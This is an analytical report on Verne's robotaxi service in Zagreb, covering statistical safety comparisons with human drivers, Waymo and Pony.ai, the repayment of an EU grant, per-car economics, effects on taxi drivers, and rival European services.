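Suppose injury crashes happen at random, at an average rate of *r* per kilometre. The probability of driving *d* kilometres without one is then e^(−*rd*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rd* is about 3. If the true rate were higher than about 3/*d*, the probability of at least one injury crash over that distance would be more than 95 per cent. So after *d* kilometres without an injury crash, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is about 3/*d*.

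At an assumed average of 6 kilometres, 5,000 of Verne's paid rides would cover 30,000 kilometres. No one has reported an injury crash on these rides. If there were none over that distance, the upper limit on the rate is one injury crash per 10,000 kilometres, or 100 per million.

Estimating the rate for human drivers also requires assumptions, though round numbers are enough for a rough comparison. If Croatia has about 11,000 injury crashes a year and its vehicles cover about 27 billion kilometres, the rate is about 0.4 crashes per million kilometres. But most crashes involve more than one vehicle, and a robotaxi company counts every crash that involves one of its cars. If the average crash involves 1.75 vehicles, the comparable human rate is about 0.7 per million kilometres.

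The upper limit for Verne is therefore about 140 times the human rate. It is this high because 30,000 kilometres is too short a distance to show how safe the cars are, and it is not evidence that they are anywhere near that dangerous. Ordinary human drivers would cover the same distance without an injury crash about 98 per cent of the time.

Using all 200,000 kilometres that the fleet had driven by September lowers the limit to 15 per million kilometres, still about twenty times the human rate. The fleet drove all of these kilometres with an operator in the car, so the count has to start again from zero for driverless rides.

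With 30 cars, each driving 130 kilometres a day as the fleet did in its first months, Verne would cover about 1.4 million kilometres a year. The table gives the time it would need to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its driverless cars do better than people:

| What Verne would show | Assumed human rate per million km | Distance needed | Time with 30 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer injury crashes, if none happens | 0.7 | 4.3 million km | 3 years |
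| Fewer injury crashes, if one happens | 0.7 | 6.8 million km | Nearly 5 years |
| The same with none, if city driving is twice as risky | 1.4 | 2.1 million km | 1.5 years |
| Fewer deaths, if none happens | 0.009 (250 deaths a year) | 330 million km | About 230 years |

If each car drove 300 kilometres a day, the three years in the first row would fall to about 16 months. A very safe service could still easily fail this test. If Verne's cars had 80 per cent fewer injury crashes per kilometre than human drivers, they would have only a 55 per cent chance of covering 4.3 million kilometres without one.

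Software updates make safety even harder to judge. Pony.ai will change the driving software many times in three years, and each version is to some extent a different driving system. Adding up the kilometres driven by different versions makes sense only if no update makes the car less safe, so someone has to test each update.

The crash in Velika Gorica counts as an injury crash under this method, whoever caused it. Verne has not published the distance of its driverless tests, but if it was 50,000 kilometres, one crash would be a rate of 20 per million kilometres, with a 95 per cent range from about 0.5 to 111. That range includes the human rate of 0.7, so the crash would not show that the driverless cars are worse than human drivers. Leaving out the crash because the other driver was to blame would be fair only if the human rate also left out crashes in which the driver was not to blame.

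Whether a robotaxi is safer than a human driver depends on which drivers it is compared with. The Croatian traffic safety bill published by the country's parliament (Hrvatski sabor, 2024) predicted that fully automated vehicles would cause fewer deaths and injuries because fewer crashes would come from drunkenness, tiredness or gross carelessness. The prediction is reasonable for drunk driving, since software can't get drunk, but the average for human drivers includes those who are drunk. A passenger who takes a taxi will usually get a sober professional, so a robotaxi could be safer than the average driver and still be less safe than the taxi.

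### Waymo's 270 million miles

Waymo has driven far enough to avoid most of these statistical problems. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Thirty cars in Zagreb would need about three centuries to cover that distance, which is about 435 million kilometres.

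Waymo's researchers explained the method in an earlier paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025). They counted every crash with a reported injury, whoever was to blame, and compared the rate with human drivers' in the same cities, using police records adjusted for unreported crashes. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 96 per cent lower for crashes between vehicles at junctions, 92 per cent lower for those with pedestrians and 82 per cent lower for those with cyclists.

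The adjustment is debatable because the researchers had to estimate how many human crashes go unreported. Waymo has to report even small crashes, while two human drivers who bump into each other may not. A lower estimate would shrink Waymo's advantage, but the researchers' estimate would have to be far too high to account for the full 82 per cent.

Safety can also be checked using insurance claims, which do not depend on police records. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, used data from the insurer Swiss Re and found that Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles. The study was only partly independent because Waymo employees helped write it. In 2025 the independent newsletter Understanding AI reviewed reports of Waymo's most serious crashes and concluded that other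 road users had caused most of them.

Waymo's results are good evidence that a driverless car can be safer than one driven by a human. It is unclear how much of this applies to Zagreb, because the service there uses Pony.ai's system, which has different sensors, software and engineers and was not tested by Waymo's results. The results do make Verne's goal believable, which a sceptic could fairly have disputed some years ago.

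The streets differ as well. Waymo has dealt with rails and stops in the road in San Francisco, which has streetcars, but trams are far more common in the centre of Zagreb. A system that handles American junctions very well could still be poor at predicting when people will run across a lane to catch a tram. A general figure for injury crashes would not reveal that weakness, because tram stops make up so little of the distance driven.

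### Pony.ai's record

Evidence about Pony.ai's own system would apply better to the Zagreb service. The company's Zagreb announcements cite 40 million driverless kilometres but don't give the number of crashes over that distance, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

At the assumed Croatian rate of 0.7 injury crashes per million kilometres, human drivers would have been in about 28 over 40 million kilometres. If Pony.ai's cars were in 19 or fewer over that distance, the company could claim with 95 per cent confidence that their rate was lower. If they were in none, the upper limit on their rate would be 0.075 per million kilometres, about a ninth of the human figure. A proper comparison would use the rate for drivers in the same Chinese cities, and a count by an insurer or a public authority would be more convincing than the company's own. Even so, Zagreb could learn more about injury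 crashes from one page of figures from Guangzhou and Shenzhen than from waiting three years.

To show that its service is safe around trams, Verne would still need local evidence, such as replays of every takeover near a tram line and closed-track tests with dummies stepping out from behind a stopped tram.

Pony.ai's best-documented failure happened in October 2021 in Fremont, California, when one of its cars hit a road divider and a sign during a driverless test. Nobody was hurt. A diagnostic check had wrongly indicated that the car had lost track of its position, and had shut down the driving system while the car was moving. California suspended the company's permit for driverless tests, and in March 2022 Pony.ai recalled the three cars that ran the same software.

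The software involved in the crash is now five years old and the present hardware is different, so the crash is weak evidence about the cars in Zagreb. It is still a warning about backup systems, because a check meant to prevent accidents caused this one. The present system's degraded mode is meant to avoid that outcome.

### How failures come to light

Several Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a California freeway in the autumn of 2026, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. According to Fortune, the company says there were no collisions or injuries, and its cars kept operating on city streets.

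None of this would show up in a count of injury crashes. A system can be very good at ordinary traffic and still misinterpret an unusual situation, which is why Waymo's 82 per cent figure and the freeway closure can both apply to the same cars. Several cars also made the mistake together. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may not, but cars running identical software tend to repeat the error until somebody changes the software or takes them off the road.

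Carscoops reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that Waymo had also issued two safety recalls by 30 November, one of which has no remedy yet. A software recall usually means an update rather than a trip to a garage, but it puts the defect on public record. A company that has issued no recalls may have looked less hard for defects.

Outsiders have found some of the faults in robotaxis. In 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars passing while the buses were stopped for children, and the school district reported the cases. No child had been hit, and Waymo recalled its software that December. Without the cameras, the pattern might have taken much longer to discover.

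A company may also withhold the most damaging facts about a crash. In October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over, a manoeuvre that was meant to bring the car to safety but did much of the harm. The state's vehicle authority suspended Cruise's driverless permits and said the company had not at first shown it the full video.

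Croatia's interior ministry can demand such recordings and ban a type of vehicle after a serious incident, but only if it learns of the incident. It will learn of a crash with injuries, but Verne may be the only one to know when a robotaxi creeps through a red light at an empty junction or edges around a police officer's raised hand. Tram drivers will pass the cars all day, so ZET, the city's public transport company, could record every time a robotaxi blocks or cuts off a tram. This would give the city a list of incidents that does not depend on Verne, and ZET could start it before the first driverless ride goes on sale.

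## Paying for the service, and what it means for drivers' jobs

At the introductory fare of €1.99, 27 rides a day bring in about €54, probably less than the cost of one safety operator's shift. Investors therefore pay for almost all of the current service. Verne also received €89.7 million of public money to develop its two-seater, and will probably have to return most or all of it.

### The private money

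Pejković told Mrazović in October that private capital pays for the entire current service and that Verne had attracted more than €150 million. He said that existing investors Uber, Kia and the Saudi investment fund were ready to invest more. Uber had announced in March that it intended to invest, and Pejković said it had since done so, but he did not say how much it invested.

On 1 September Verne had put its total funding at more than €140 million, according to IntelliNews' *Croatia's robotaxi project faces scrutiny over €89.7mn EU funding* (2026). The extra €10 million in the later figure could be new investment or rounding. Verne has raised roughly €50 million since February 2024, when the total was about €100 million.

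Pejković said the next funding round would be much larger, that new investors wanted to join, and that the money would pay for expansion to other cities. A chief executive about to raise money has an incentive to sound optimistic, and he gave no amount or date.

### The recovery plan grant

The grant is older than the name Verne. In 2021, Mate Rimac appeared at his campus with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and promised a fleet of robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals in Zagreb by 2024, according to the technology news site The Recursive. He promised Level 5 cars, which would have been more ambitious than Verne's current Level 4 service because they can drive anywhere a person can, not only within a service area.

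Croatia awarded the project €179.5 million from its EU-funded recovery plan and paid about half of it in advance, according to Večernji.hr's *Rimac vraća 89,7 milijuna eura! Verne predao ključnu dokumentaciju*. The company received the advance in July 2023. The project's official title, as given in Novi list's *Rimčev Verne ne traži nadoknadu troškova za robotaksije. Morat će vratiti milijune* (2026), covers the "research, development and production" of new vehicles and the infrastructure for them, and the production part later caused trouble.

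A company that receives such an advance must justify it by spending money on the approved work and submitting the costs to SAFU, the agency that manages the contract. SAFU decides which costs are eligible, and the grant covers a share of those. The company must return any part of the advance that it has not justified by the end.

Glas Slavonije's *Što se događa s Rimčevim projektom robotaksija?* (2026) reports that SAFU had accepted €17.1 million of costs by the end of August 2026. The grant covered €8.77 million of this, or about 51 per cent. If it covered the same share of the whole project, the company would need about €350 million of eligible costs to qualify for the full grant. Three years after the advance, SAFU had accepted about 5 per cent of that amount.

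The project also had to produce results. In December 2025 Croatia's transport ministry confirmed that the company had presented 60 prototypes and that the required tests had taken place, according to Total Croatia News' *Robotaxis to Drive on Zagreb’s Roads Next Year?* (2025). The state needed this result too, because it was a condition for Croatia's eighth EU payment, worth about €897 million for the whole country. (The similarity to Verne's €89.7 million is a coincidence.) The ministry therefore had a strong interest in finding that the prototypes met the requirements, though this is no evidence that they didn't.

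The other targets were harder. Verne was to give people with disabilities 50,000 free vouchers for rides in fully automated vehicles, produce vehicles adapted to their needs and set up the infrastructure. Glas Slavonije reported that Verne's request for more time on the project had been approved on 8 April 2026, the day the paid rides began.

The project ended on 30 August, eleven days before Verne began driverless tests with passengers. Even if rides with a safety operator had counted, a service carrying 27 customers a day would take about five years to provide one ride for each of 50,000 vouchers.

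### The critics and Verne's reply

In August several sources told the news site Index.hr that Rimac had no proof of having produced a vehicle that met the project's conditions (*Gotovo je. Propao je projekt robotaksija, Rimac mora vratiti desetke milijuna eura*). Other critics had doubted the project from the start. The Recursive reports that Croatians called Rimac a "fog seller", a local idiom for someone who sells promises, and considers much of the disbelief justified.

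Verne answered on 1 September that the authorities had verified all the required prototypes and tests. It offered to return the advance if the final assessment found that it had not met its obligations. In October Pejković added that Verne had achieved a large part of the goals and had spent the grant money only on the two-seater.

The critics and Verne disagree partly because the critics are talking about production cars and Verne is talking about prototypes. A prototype can show that a design works, but production means a factory can build the same car repeatedly. Verne may well have delivered 60 prototypes without producing a single vehicle that met the conditions. In October it was still developing the two-seater, which supports the critics on production.

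Cindrić's explanation that no suitable rules exist for the two-seater is partly reasonable, since Verne can't write the rules itself. But when the company accepted a grant with a deadline for a kind of car that nobody had yet approved, it took the risk that the rules would come too late.

### How much has to go back

Verne filed its final claim on 29 September, the last day allowed, and included no further costs. HRT's *Tvrtka Vern Mate Rimca vraća sav dodijeljeni novac* (2026) reported that SAFU interpreted this to mean that the company would return the entire €89.7 million. The next morning, Poslovni dnevnik's *Verne predao završni zahtjev bez novih troškova* reported that SAFU was still checking how much Verne had to repay.

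SAFU's figures from August show that accepted costs don't cover about €80.9 million of the advance, and SAFU had already said that a company can't keep an unjustified part. That leaves only €8.77 million, less than a tenth of the money, in dispute. SAFU could let Verne keep it, reduce it through what the contract calls a financial correction, or terminate the contract and reclaim everything.

Pejković was still waiting for the decision in mid-October and repeated that Verne would return the whole sum if necessary. SAFU does not appear to have announced a result by early December.

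Even the smaller amount is more than half of all the private capital Verne says it has raised. If most of the advance is still in the bank, repaying it would have little effect on Verne's finances. If Verne has spent it on things SAFU did not accept, the repayment has to come from investors' money. Pejković did not say which was the case. Private money may pay for the Arcfoxes, as he says, but the repayment could leave less of it for them.

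Returning the €89.7 million does not fully compensate the state. At an assumed interest rate of 3 per cent, the use of that money for three years is worth about €8 million, which Verne keeps unless the contract makes it pay interest. IntelliNews reports that finance minister Tomislav Ćorić praised the idea of the project but was unsure whether Croatia could spend the returned money on something else, because the deadline for the recovery plan's targets had passed on 31 August.

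### One car for one day

A rough calculation for a single car shows what would have to change for fares to pay for the service. The present fare, the 2.7 rides and 130 kilometres a day, the 14 hours of service and the legal minimum of one remote operator per ten cars come from earlier sections, and 25 per cent is Croatia's standard rate of VAT. The rest are assumptions:

- An hour of staff time costs €15, including taxes and contributions.
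- A car with its driving kit costs €60,000 in Zagreb and lasts five years.
- Electricity costs 6 cents per kilometre, and Verne pays Pony.ai 10 cents per kilometre for the driving system.
- Insurance, cleaning, repairs and parking cost €25 a day.
- An ordinary taxi ride in Zagreb costs €8 and covers 6 kilometres, and the car drives another 4 kilometres empty to reach the passenger.

Twenty rides of 40 minutes each would fill almost all of a 14-hour day, so the last column assumes the driverless cars run around the clock.

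| Euros per car per day | Present use, with operator | Present use, without operator | 20 driverless rides at €8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fares after VAT | 4 | 4 | 128 |
| Safety operator | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Charging | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Insurance, cleaning, repairs, parking | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Remote staff | 21 | 21 | 36 |
| Driving-system fee | 13 | 13 | 20 |
| Total cost | 310 | 100 | 126 |
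| Result | −306 | −96 | +2 |

Ten cars would lose about €1.1 million a year at the present rate. That would be a large loss for a taxi company, but Verne has €150 million from investors, so it can afford to keep selling cheap rides while it learns. The income figure is probably too low, because Uber passengers may pay more than €1.99, but even at €8 each, 2.7 rides would bring in only €17 after VAT.

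The operator accounts for two-thirds of the current cost. In less than ten months, one car's operators cost as much as the car. At €8 a ride, a car with an operator would need about 60 rides in 14 hours to break even, but it has time for only about 21. To break even with 15 rides a day, it would have to charge about €26 a ride.

Removing the operator is not enough, because an empty car still loses €96 a day. The car also needs customers at a normal fare, about seven times as many as it has now. It is an accident of the assumptions that 20 rides come out almost exactly at break-even, and small changes tip the result either way:

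| Change to the driverless case | Result per car per day |
|---|---|
| One remote operator for 30 cars instead of ten | +€26 |
| Fare of €10 | +€34 |
| Fare of €7 | −€14 |
| Uber keeps a fifth of every fare after VAT | −€24 |
| 12 rides a day | −€36 |

The commission matters because Uber is the easiest way for Verne to find customers. A car full of Uber passengers could lose money while a slightly emptier one booked through Verne's own app makes a profit. Verne cannot move to 30 cars per remote operator unless the Croatian authorities relax their rules.

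Raising the fare may be easier than it looks. In spring 2025 the price-comparison company Obi found that a Waymo ride in San Francisco cost about $20 on average, compared with less than $16 for an Uber. Many passengers evidently paid extra to ride without a driver. But San Francisco is much richer than Zagreb, and some of those passengers were probably tourists who wanted to try a robotaxi once.

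The Next Web reported in April that Pony.ai had reached break-even on its "unit economics" in two of China's largest cities, meaning that a car's income covered the cost of running it. In November 2025 Pony.ai said that its newest cars in Guangzhou averaged 23 rides and 299 yuan (about €36) a day. Twenty rides a day are therefore possible in a busy service, but under the assumptions for Zagreb, €36 would not even pay for the car and its charging. Either the assumptions are too pessimistic or running a robotaxi is much cheaper in China. Pony.ai doesn't have to ship its cars to Europe or pay anyone else for the driving system, and it plans on fewer remote staff per car.

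Unit economics exclude the cost of engineers, managers and other staff whose work is not tied to a particular car. Pony.ai made a large operating loss in 2025 even though its cars in Guangzhou paid for themselves. If Verne had an office of 100 people who cost €40,000 each a year, and every car earned €26 a day, it would need about 420 cars to pay for that office. Thirty cars in Zagreb are enough to test whether the idea works but can hardly support the company.

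### Cheap drivers are hard to undercut

Robotaxis make the most economic sense where drivers are expensive. Sensors and chips cost about the same everywhere, while drivers are paid much less in Zagreb than in San Francisco, so Verne saves less by removing the driver than a company in San Francisco would.

Verne's real competitors, self-employed drivers, may cost even less than the €15 an hour in the table. A driver who completes three €8 rides in two hours takes in €12 an hour. If €5 of that goes on the car, energy and commission, the driver keeps €7. A driver with a small enough turnover also charges no VAT, while Verne has to pay €1.60 in VAT on every €8 fare. A robotaxi can therefore be cheaper to run than a taxi with an employed driver and still struggle to compete with self-employed drivers who work long hours for little money.

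### From safety operators to remote staff

So far the service has probably created more work than it has taken from taxi drivers. If an ordinary driver completes 15 rides in a shift, Verne's 27 rides a day replace fewer than two drivers' shifts. If all ten cars are on the road for the full 14 hours each day, the service needs about 25 full-time safety operators. Each operator would average about one and a half customer rides per eight-hour shift.

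These jobs are meant to disappear. If the cars run day and night, staffing the three remote posts for 30 driverless cars takes about 13 full-time workers. Keeping one more person on call at all hours to clean cars and recover stranded ones would take another four. At 20 rides a day each, the 30 cars would carry as many passengers as 40 taxi drivers on shift every day, which would take 56 drivers working five days a week.

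About 17 jobs would replace the work of 56 drivers if every passenger would otherwise have taken a taxi. Some would have taken the tram, driven themselves or stayed at home. If half of all passengers would have done one of these instead, the robotaxis would replace the work of 28 drivers. The new jobs may suit some of those drivers, because a remote operator needs a driving licence, but a good taxi driver won't necessarily be good at watching ten screens.

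If Zagreb had a thousand taxi drivers, 56 would be 5.6 per cent of them. It would take about 540 robotaxis, each giving 20 rides a day, to do the work of a thousand drivers. Verne has far fewer, but the city's draft traffic rule would let it or a competitor reach that number without asking the city to raise a limit.

### Lower earnings before lost jobs

Competition from robotaxis would reduce taxi drivers' incomes long before it led to recorded job losses, because a self-employed driver with fewer customers is still employed. If a driver takes €100 a day in fares and has €40 in fixed costs, losing 5 per cent of the fares to robotaxis would cut the driver's income from €60 to €55, or by about 8 per cent.

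The effect on drivers' income also depends on which rides the robotaxis take. Verne started its driverless tests on the road to the airport, and airport rides are usually among the longest and best paid. Drivers who lost those rides and kept the short trips in the centre would lose a larger share of their income than of their passengers.

Uber's app could change drivers' hours too. A robotaxi costs nearly as much parked as working, so its owner wants it busy all day. Human drivers cost Uber nothing while they wait. It is therefore cheapest to give robotaxis the steady demand and use human drivers for the peaks, such as a wet Friday evening. Drivers would still have plenty of work at peak times, but they would wait longer in between, at their own expense.

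Zagreb's taxi drivers protested when Uber arrived in 2015, and a new transport law opened the taxi market further in 2018. Uber brought in more drivers, so those who lost customers to it could at least sign up, whereas a robotaxi company has work for only a few people.

Robotaxis can quickly become a large part of a market. In San Francisco, Waymo had about a quarter of ride-hailing bookings in its service area by spring 2025, less than two years after it began charging the public there for driverless rides, according to estimates by the data company YipitData. Drivers' lost income can't be inferred from that share, because some passengers may have been new to ride-hailing. Measuring the loss would require comparing drivers' hourly earnings after costs with those in similar cities without robotaxis, and accounting for drivers who had already stopped driving.

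In Wuhan, where the Chinese technology company Baidu was running several hundred robotaxis, a taxi company asked the authorities in 2024 to restrict them, saying its drivers were earning less. The taxi company had an obvious interest in making that claim. Baidu was also charging as little as 4 yuan for a ride that cost at least 18 yuan with a driver, so its subsidies may have hurt drivers as much as its technology did. Verne's €1.99 fare works in the same way. It does drivers little harm while the service has ten cars, but hundreds of cars at that price would take customers from them even if each ride cost Verne far more than it earned.

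Croatia's proposed taxi rules could add to the pressure on drivers. They would require a separate city permit for every taxi, which would let Zagreb limit the number of taxis if the law allows it to refuse permits. If the city limited taxis but not robotaxis, it would unintentionally favour robotaxis.

Some unions want robotaxis to carry a human safety operator. In Boston, the Teamsters, a large American transport union, backed a 2025 proposal to require one in every car. Such a rule would protect jobs only if companies kept running the cars. In Zagreb, on the figures above, a car with an operator would need about 60 rides a day at €8, so a similar rule there would be close to a ban.

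## Taking the service to other cities, and whether Zagreb was first in Europe

In April, Verne said it had launched Europe's first commercial robotaxi service. In September, Verne and Pony.ai said their driverless tests were the first of their kind on Europe's public roads. The first claim is false if Moscow counts as part of Europe, and the second depends on how one distinguishes a robotaxi from a driverless shuttle.

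### Paid rides before April 2026

The Russian technology company Yandex sold rides in self-driving cars before Verne did. It began with free rides in 2018 in Innopolis, a small town near Kazan. In 2023 it opened a service in Yasenevo, a district in south-west Moscow. Passengers ordered through its taxi app and paid a flat fare of about 100 roubles, and an engineer sat at the wheel. Verne launched almost three years later with much the same arrangement.

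Yandex may have restricted who could book at first, but Verne had a waiting list, so the same objection would apply to its service in Zagreb. By "Europe", Verne probably meant the EU and its neighbours. As far as is known, Verne could accurately have called its service "the EU's first paid robotaxi service".

Several projects in the EU carried passengers before Verne did, but as trials. The EU Urban Mobility Observatory's *KIRA project launches Germany's first autonomous public transport shuttles* (2025) describes Level 4 shuttles that registered test users could book in Langen and Egelsbach, near Frankfurt, from June 2025. *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* is wrong to call Zagreb the first trial in Europe, because KIRA began ten months earlier. KIRA does not disprove Verne's claim, though, since Verne claimed to be the first commercial service and KIRA was a public transport test.

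Volkswagen has been testing self-driving vans in Hamburg and works with the local transport association, DW reports. *FMF26 Keynotes* (2026), a survey of the field by the Swiss car importer AMAG, includes a project in Oslo by the transport authority Ruter and the operating company Holo. Both cities have used safety drivers and treated the vehicles as an addition to buses and trains. Belgium's best-known trial, in Leuven, uses a minibus rather than a taxi.

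By the stricter test of when anyone could book, Verne's service did not open until 19 August, when Uber began offering the cars. Uber and the British company Wayve opened their London service on 3 September, according to Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026). That puts Zagreb ahead of London by 15 days instead of five months. Wayve (2026) calls its rides "supervised" and claims only to be the first in the UK, which is more careful than Verne's wording.

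If "commercial robotaxi" means a paid ride with nobody at the wheel, the April claim is false, because Verne did not sell such rides then and still does not.

### Driverless rides before September 2026

Verne and Pony.ai used narrower wording for the September tests. Gasgoo's *Pony.ai, Verne Launch Europe's First Fully Driverless Robotaxi Passenger Testing* (2026) limits the claim to tests of fully driverless robotaxis carrying passengers. The companies' own headline, *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb* (2026), also refers to test rides. Fares and public booking are therefore irrelevant to this claim.

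Driverless shuttles are the main challenge to the claim that Zagreb was first in Europe. Tech.eu reports that the French company EasyMile was the first to offer a fully driverless Level 4 shuttle, and lists Toulouse among the places where EasyMile's shuttles have run on public roads. EasyMile had permission to run a shuttle there without an attendant several years before Verne's tests. By November 2025, WeRide, a Chinese developer of driving systems, also had permits in France and Belgium and had put a driverless minibus into service at a business park near Valence, France.

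These vehicles were small buses on short fixed routes, most of them slow, while a robotaxi normally takes passengers where they want to go. But Verne also picked the route for passengers in its September tests, so in that respect the tests resembled a shuttle service.

Verne's service was new because the Arcfox drives to the airport in ordinary traffic, which is much harder than following a short loop around a hospital or a business park. The claim that Zagreb was first in Europe is fair for passenger cars in city traffic, but it would be false for driverless passenger transport in general, which is how a hurried reader may take it.

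The German company Vay delivers cars with nobody inside, but a person steers them remotely, so its service does not contradict the claim that Zagreb was first in Europe.

Moscow is again the hardest case. Yandex has been working towards removing the engineers from its cars there, and if it carried passengers without one before 10 September, Zagreb was not first in Europe as a whole.

### The rivals by December

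In early December 2026, no company outside Russia appeared to be selling driverless robotaxi rides to the European public. Waymo was the most likely to start. In January it had announced a driverless service in London for the fourth quarter of the year, but the service did not yet seem to have opened to paying passengers.

The Furttal, a valley near Zurich, may be the closest to driverless service. In November 2025 WeRide received a permit to run fully driverless commercial rides there once testing is complete. Earlier in 2026 the cars were still driving with a supervisor and no passengers, according to ITAS, a German research institute that surveys the valley's residents. *Robotaxis im Furttal absolvieren rund 100 Fahrten* (Rychlewska, 2026) reported at the start of November that passengers had booked about 100 rides in the first month of service, or three or four a day, compared with 27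 a day in Zagreb. This passenger service began after Verne's September tests, so it does not undermine the claim about those tests, even if the Furttal cars had no staff on board.

| Place and companies | Passengers since | Fare | Who can book | Who is at the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow (Yandex) | 2023 | About 100 roubles at first | Taxi app users in one district | An engineer at first |
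| Langen and Egelsbach (KIRA) | June 2025 | Apparently none | Registered test users | Safety driver |
| Hamburg (Volkswagen) | 2025 | Apparently none | Test users | Safety driver |
| Zagreb (Verne, Pony.ai, Uber) | April 2026 | €1.99 in Verne's app at launch | Approved users; anyone through Uber since August | Safety operator |
| Luxembourg (Pony.ai, Stellantis, Bolt) | Pilot began June 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Safety driver |
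| London (Wayve, Uber) | September 2026 | Probably Uber's usual price | Uber users | Safety driver |
| Furttal (WeRide) | About October 2026 | Unclear | Users of the project's app | Unclear |
| Munich (Momenta, Uber) | November 2026 | Free | People who apply for a place | Safety driver |

The London cars are Ford Mustang Mach-Es, according to Lewis's *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London* (2026). The free rides in Munich use a driving system from the Chinese company Momenta, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Autonomes Fahren in München* (2026).

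WeRide and Uber wanted to start a robotaxi service in Greater Zurich by the end of the year if the Swiss transport office agreed, according to Switzerland Global Enterprise's *WeRide and Uber set sights on bringing Robotaxi services to Zurich* (2026). They have also announced a test in Madrid. Even if Verne sells its first driverless ride on schedule in 2027, another company may well have done so first in Europe.

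### What Verne has signed, and what it has announced

Verne's list of future cities has hardly changed in two years, but the company now describes its progress with them in weaker terms. In June 2024 it spoke of agreements with 11 cities, according to Domus' *Rimac to launch the Verne self-dricing robotaxi in Europe in 2026* (2024). TechInsights' *Rimac Previews Verne Ride-Sharing Service* reported that service would begin in 11 cities, most of them European, in 2027. By April 2026, Verne said it had "begun permitting discussions" with 11 cities in the EU, the UK and the Middle East, and was considering more than 30 others.

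Both descriptions could be true, since a city may sign a letter welcoming a robotaxi service and start discussing permits two years later. But such a letter commits neither side to much, and Verne has not published the agreements or a list of the cities. Until it does, the 11 cities show Verne's ambition more than its progress. Starting in all of them in 2027 looks unrealistic for a company that plans to take the operators out of its Zagreb cars in the same year.

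In October Verne told Mrazović that tests were already under way in some of the other European cities on its list, but it did not name the cities. The tests could be anything from one car collecting map data to a fleet driving itself.

Verne's expansion plans are most concrete in Berlin. *Robotaxi-Dienst Verne bereitet Start in Berlin vor* (2026) reports that Verne confirmed to the trade publication electrive in November that it was building up an operation in Germany. The report also mentions two job advertisements, which show that Verne intends to spend money there, but the company still has to obtain the permits. In March, The Next Web's *Uber, Pony.ai, and Rimac's Verne announce Europe's first commercial robotaxi service* (2026) had already described Germany and the UK as priority markets.

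Pony.ai and Uber have larger plans, which may not include Verne outside Zagreb. In August they announced an expanded agreement for more than 2,000 robotaxis in Zagreb and four other European cities. They did not name the other four or say when they would reach that number, according to newmobility.news' *Pony.ai and Uber plan over 2,000 robotaxis in Europe* (2026). Local partners are to own and run the fleets. The Next Web's *Pony.ai and Uber to put more than 2,000 Chinese robotaxis* names Verne as the partner in Zagreb, but other companies could fill that role in the other four cities.

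Both of Verne's partners, Pony.ai and Uber, already work with other companies. Pony.ai is testing converted Peugeot vans in Luxembourg with Bolt, which competes with Uber, while Uber works with Wayve in London and Momenta in Munich. These partnerships let them enter several countries without depending on a small company from Zagreb. Verne therefore has to offer something a local taxi firm or leasing company cannot, which at the moment is mainly its experience of getting a service approved and running it.

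Pony.ai could stay within the EU's limit of 1,500 cars per type and year by spreading the 2,000 cars over two years or using more than one model. A more serious difficulty, according to Popa, is that Croatia cleared the September rides under its national rules, and such permission is not valid in other countries.

### What Verne would have to do again in Berlin

If Verne started in Berlin with ten Arcfoxes and a service area of 90 square kilometres, the same as in Zagreb, it would cover about a tenth of the city.

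In a new city, the service would first need a map of the area it will cover. If that area is 90 square kilometres, with ten kilometres of street per square kilometre, mapping cars would have to drive 5,400 kilometres to cover every street three times in each direction. Five cars driving at 20 km/h for six hours a day could finish in nine days. Checking the map and adding the traffic rules would take longer, and somebody would have to keep the map up to date for as long as the service runs.

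The system then has to learn how people drive in Berlin. In Zagreb, the cars are not allowed to turn right at a red light, but in Berlin they can do so after a full stop, only at junctions with a small green-arrow sign. Missing the sign would only annoy the drivers behind, but a car that detects a sign that isn't there could hit a pedestrian.

In the Furttal, for example, this preparation took roughly 14 months from mapping to the first passengers, for an area with 110 kilometres of road and about 460 stops. The project was mapping the valley in August 2025, according to immo-invest.ch's *Pilot project for intelligent automated mobility is progressing* (2025). WeRide's system learned Swiss traffic rules and typical local situations during a training phase, according to ioki, which manages the fleet. A driving school helped with the tests, Wood reports.

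Pony.ai's estimate of less than two weeks to adapt to a new city must therefore cover only a small part of the work. Verne might still be faster than the Swiss project, because its cars have already been adapted to European road signs and trams. Verne could also copy the Furttal's fixed stops, which let staff check each stopping place beforehand so that the car does not have to find one on a busy street.

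Verne would also need new permits. Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021. The federal vehicle authority approves the vehicle, and state authorities approve the area where it may drive. Berlin is both a city and a state, so the city itself approves the area there. A company that carries paying passengers needs a further permit under the passenger transport law. A technically qualified supervisor, much like Croatia's remote intervention operator, must be able to switch the vehicle off from outside or approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes.

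If the Arcfox has an EU type approval, Germany has to recognise it. If each car has only an individual Croatian certificate, Verne may have to repeat much of the vehicle approval there. In either case, a licence from the Croatian transport ministry is not valid in Germany.

Other countries divide responsibility for approval differently. Britain's main law on self-driving vehicles is not due to take full effect until 2027. Until then, companies need a special permit for driverless passenger services, and in London the transport authority must also consent. In Switzerland, the federal roads office (ASTRA) decides on trials. Its list of approved trials includes an automated bus. The safety driver first moves to the passenger seat, with only an emergency stop. Later, the bus drives under remote supervision, with an attendant who only helps passengers.

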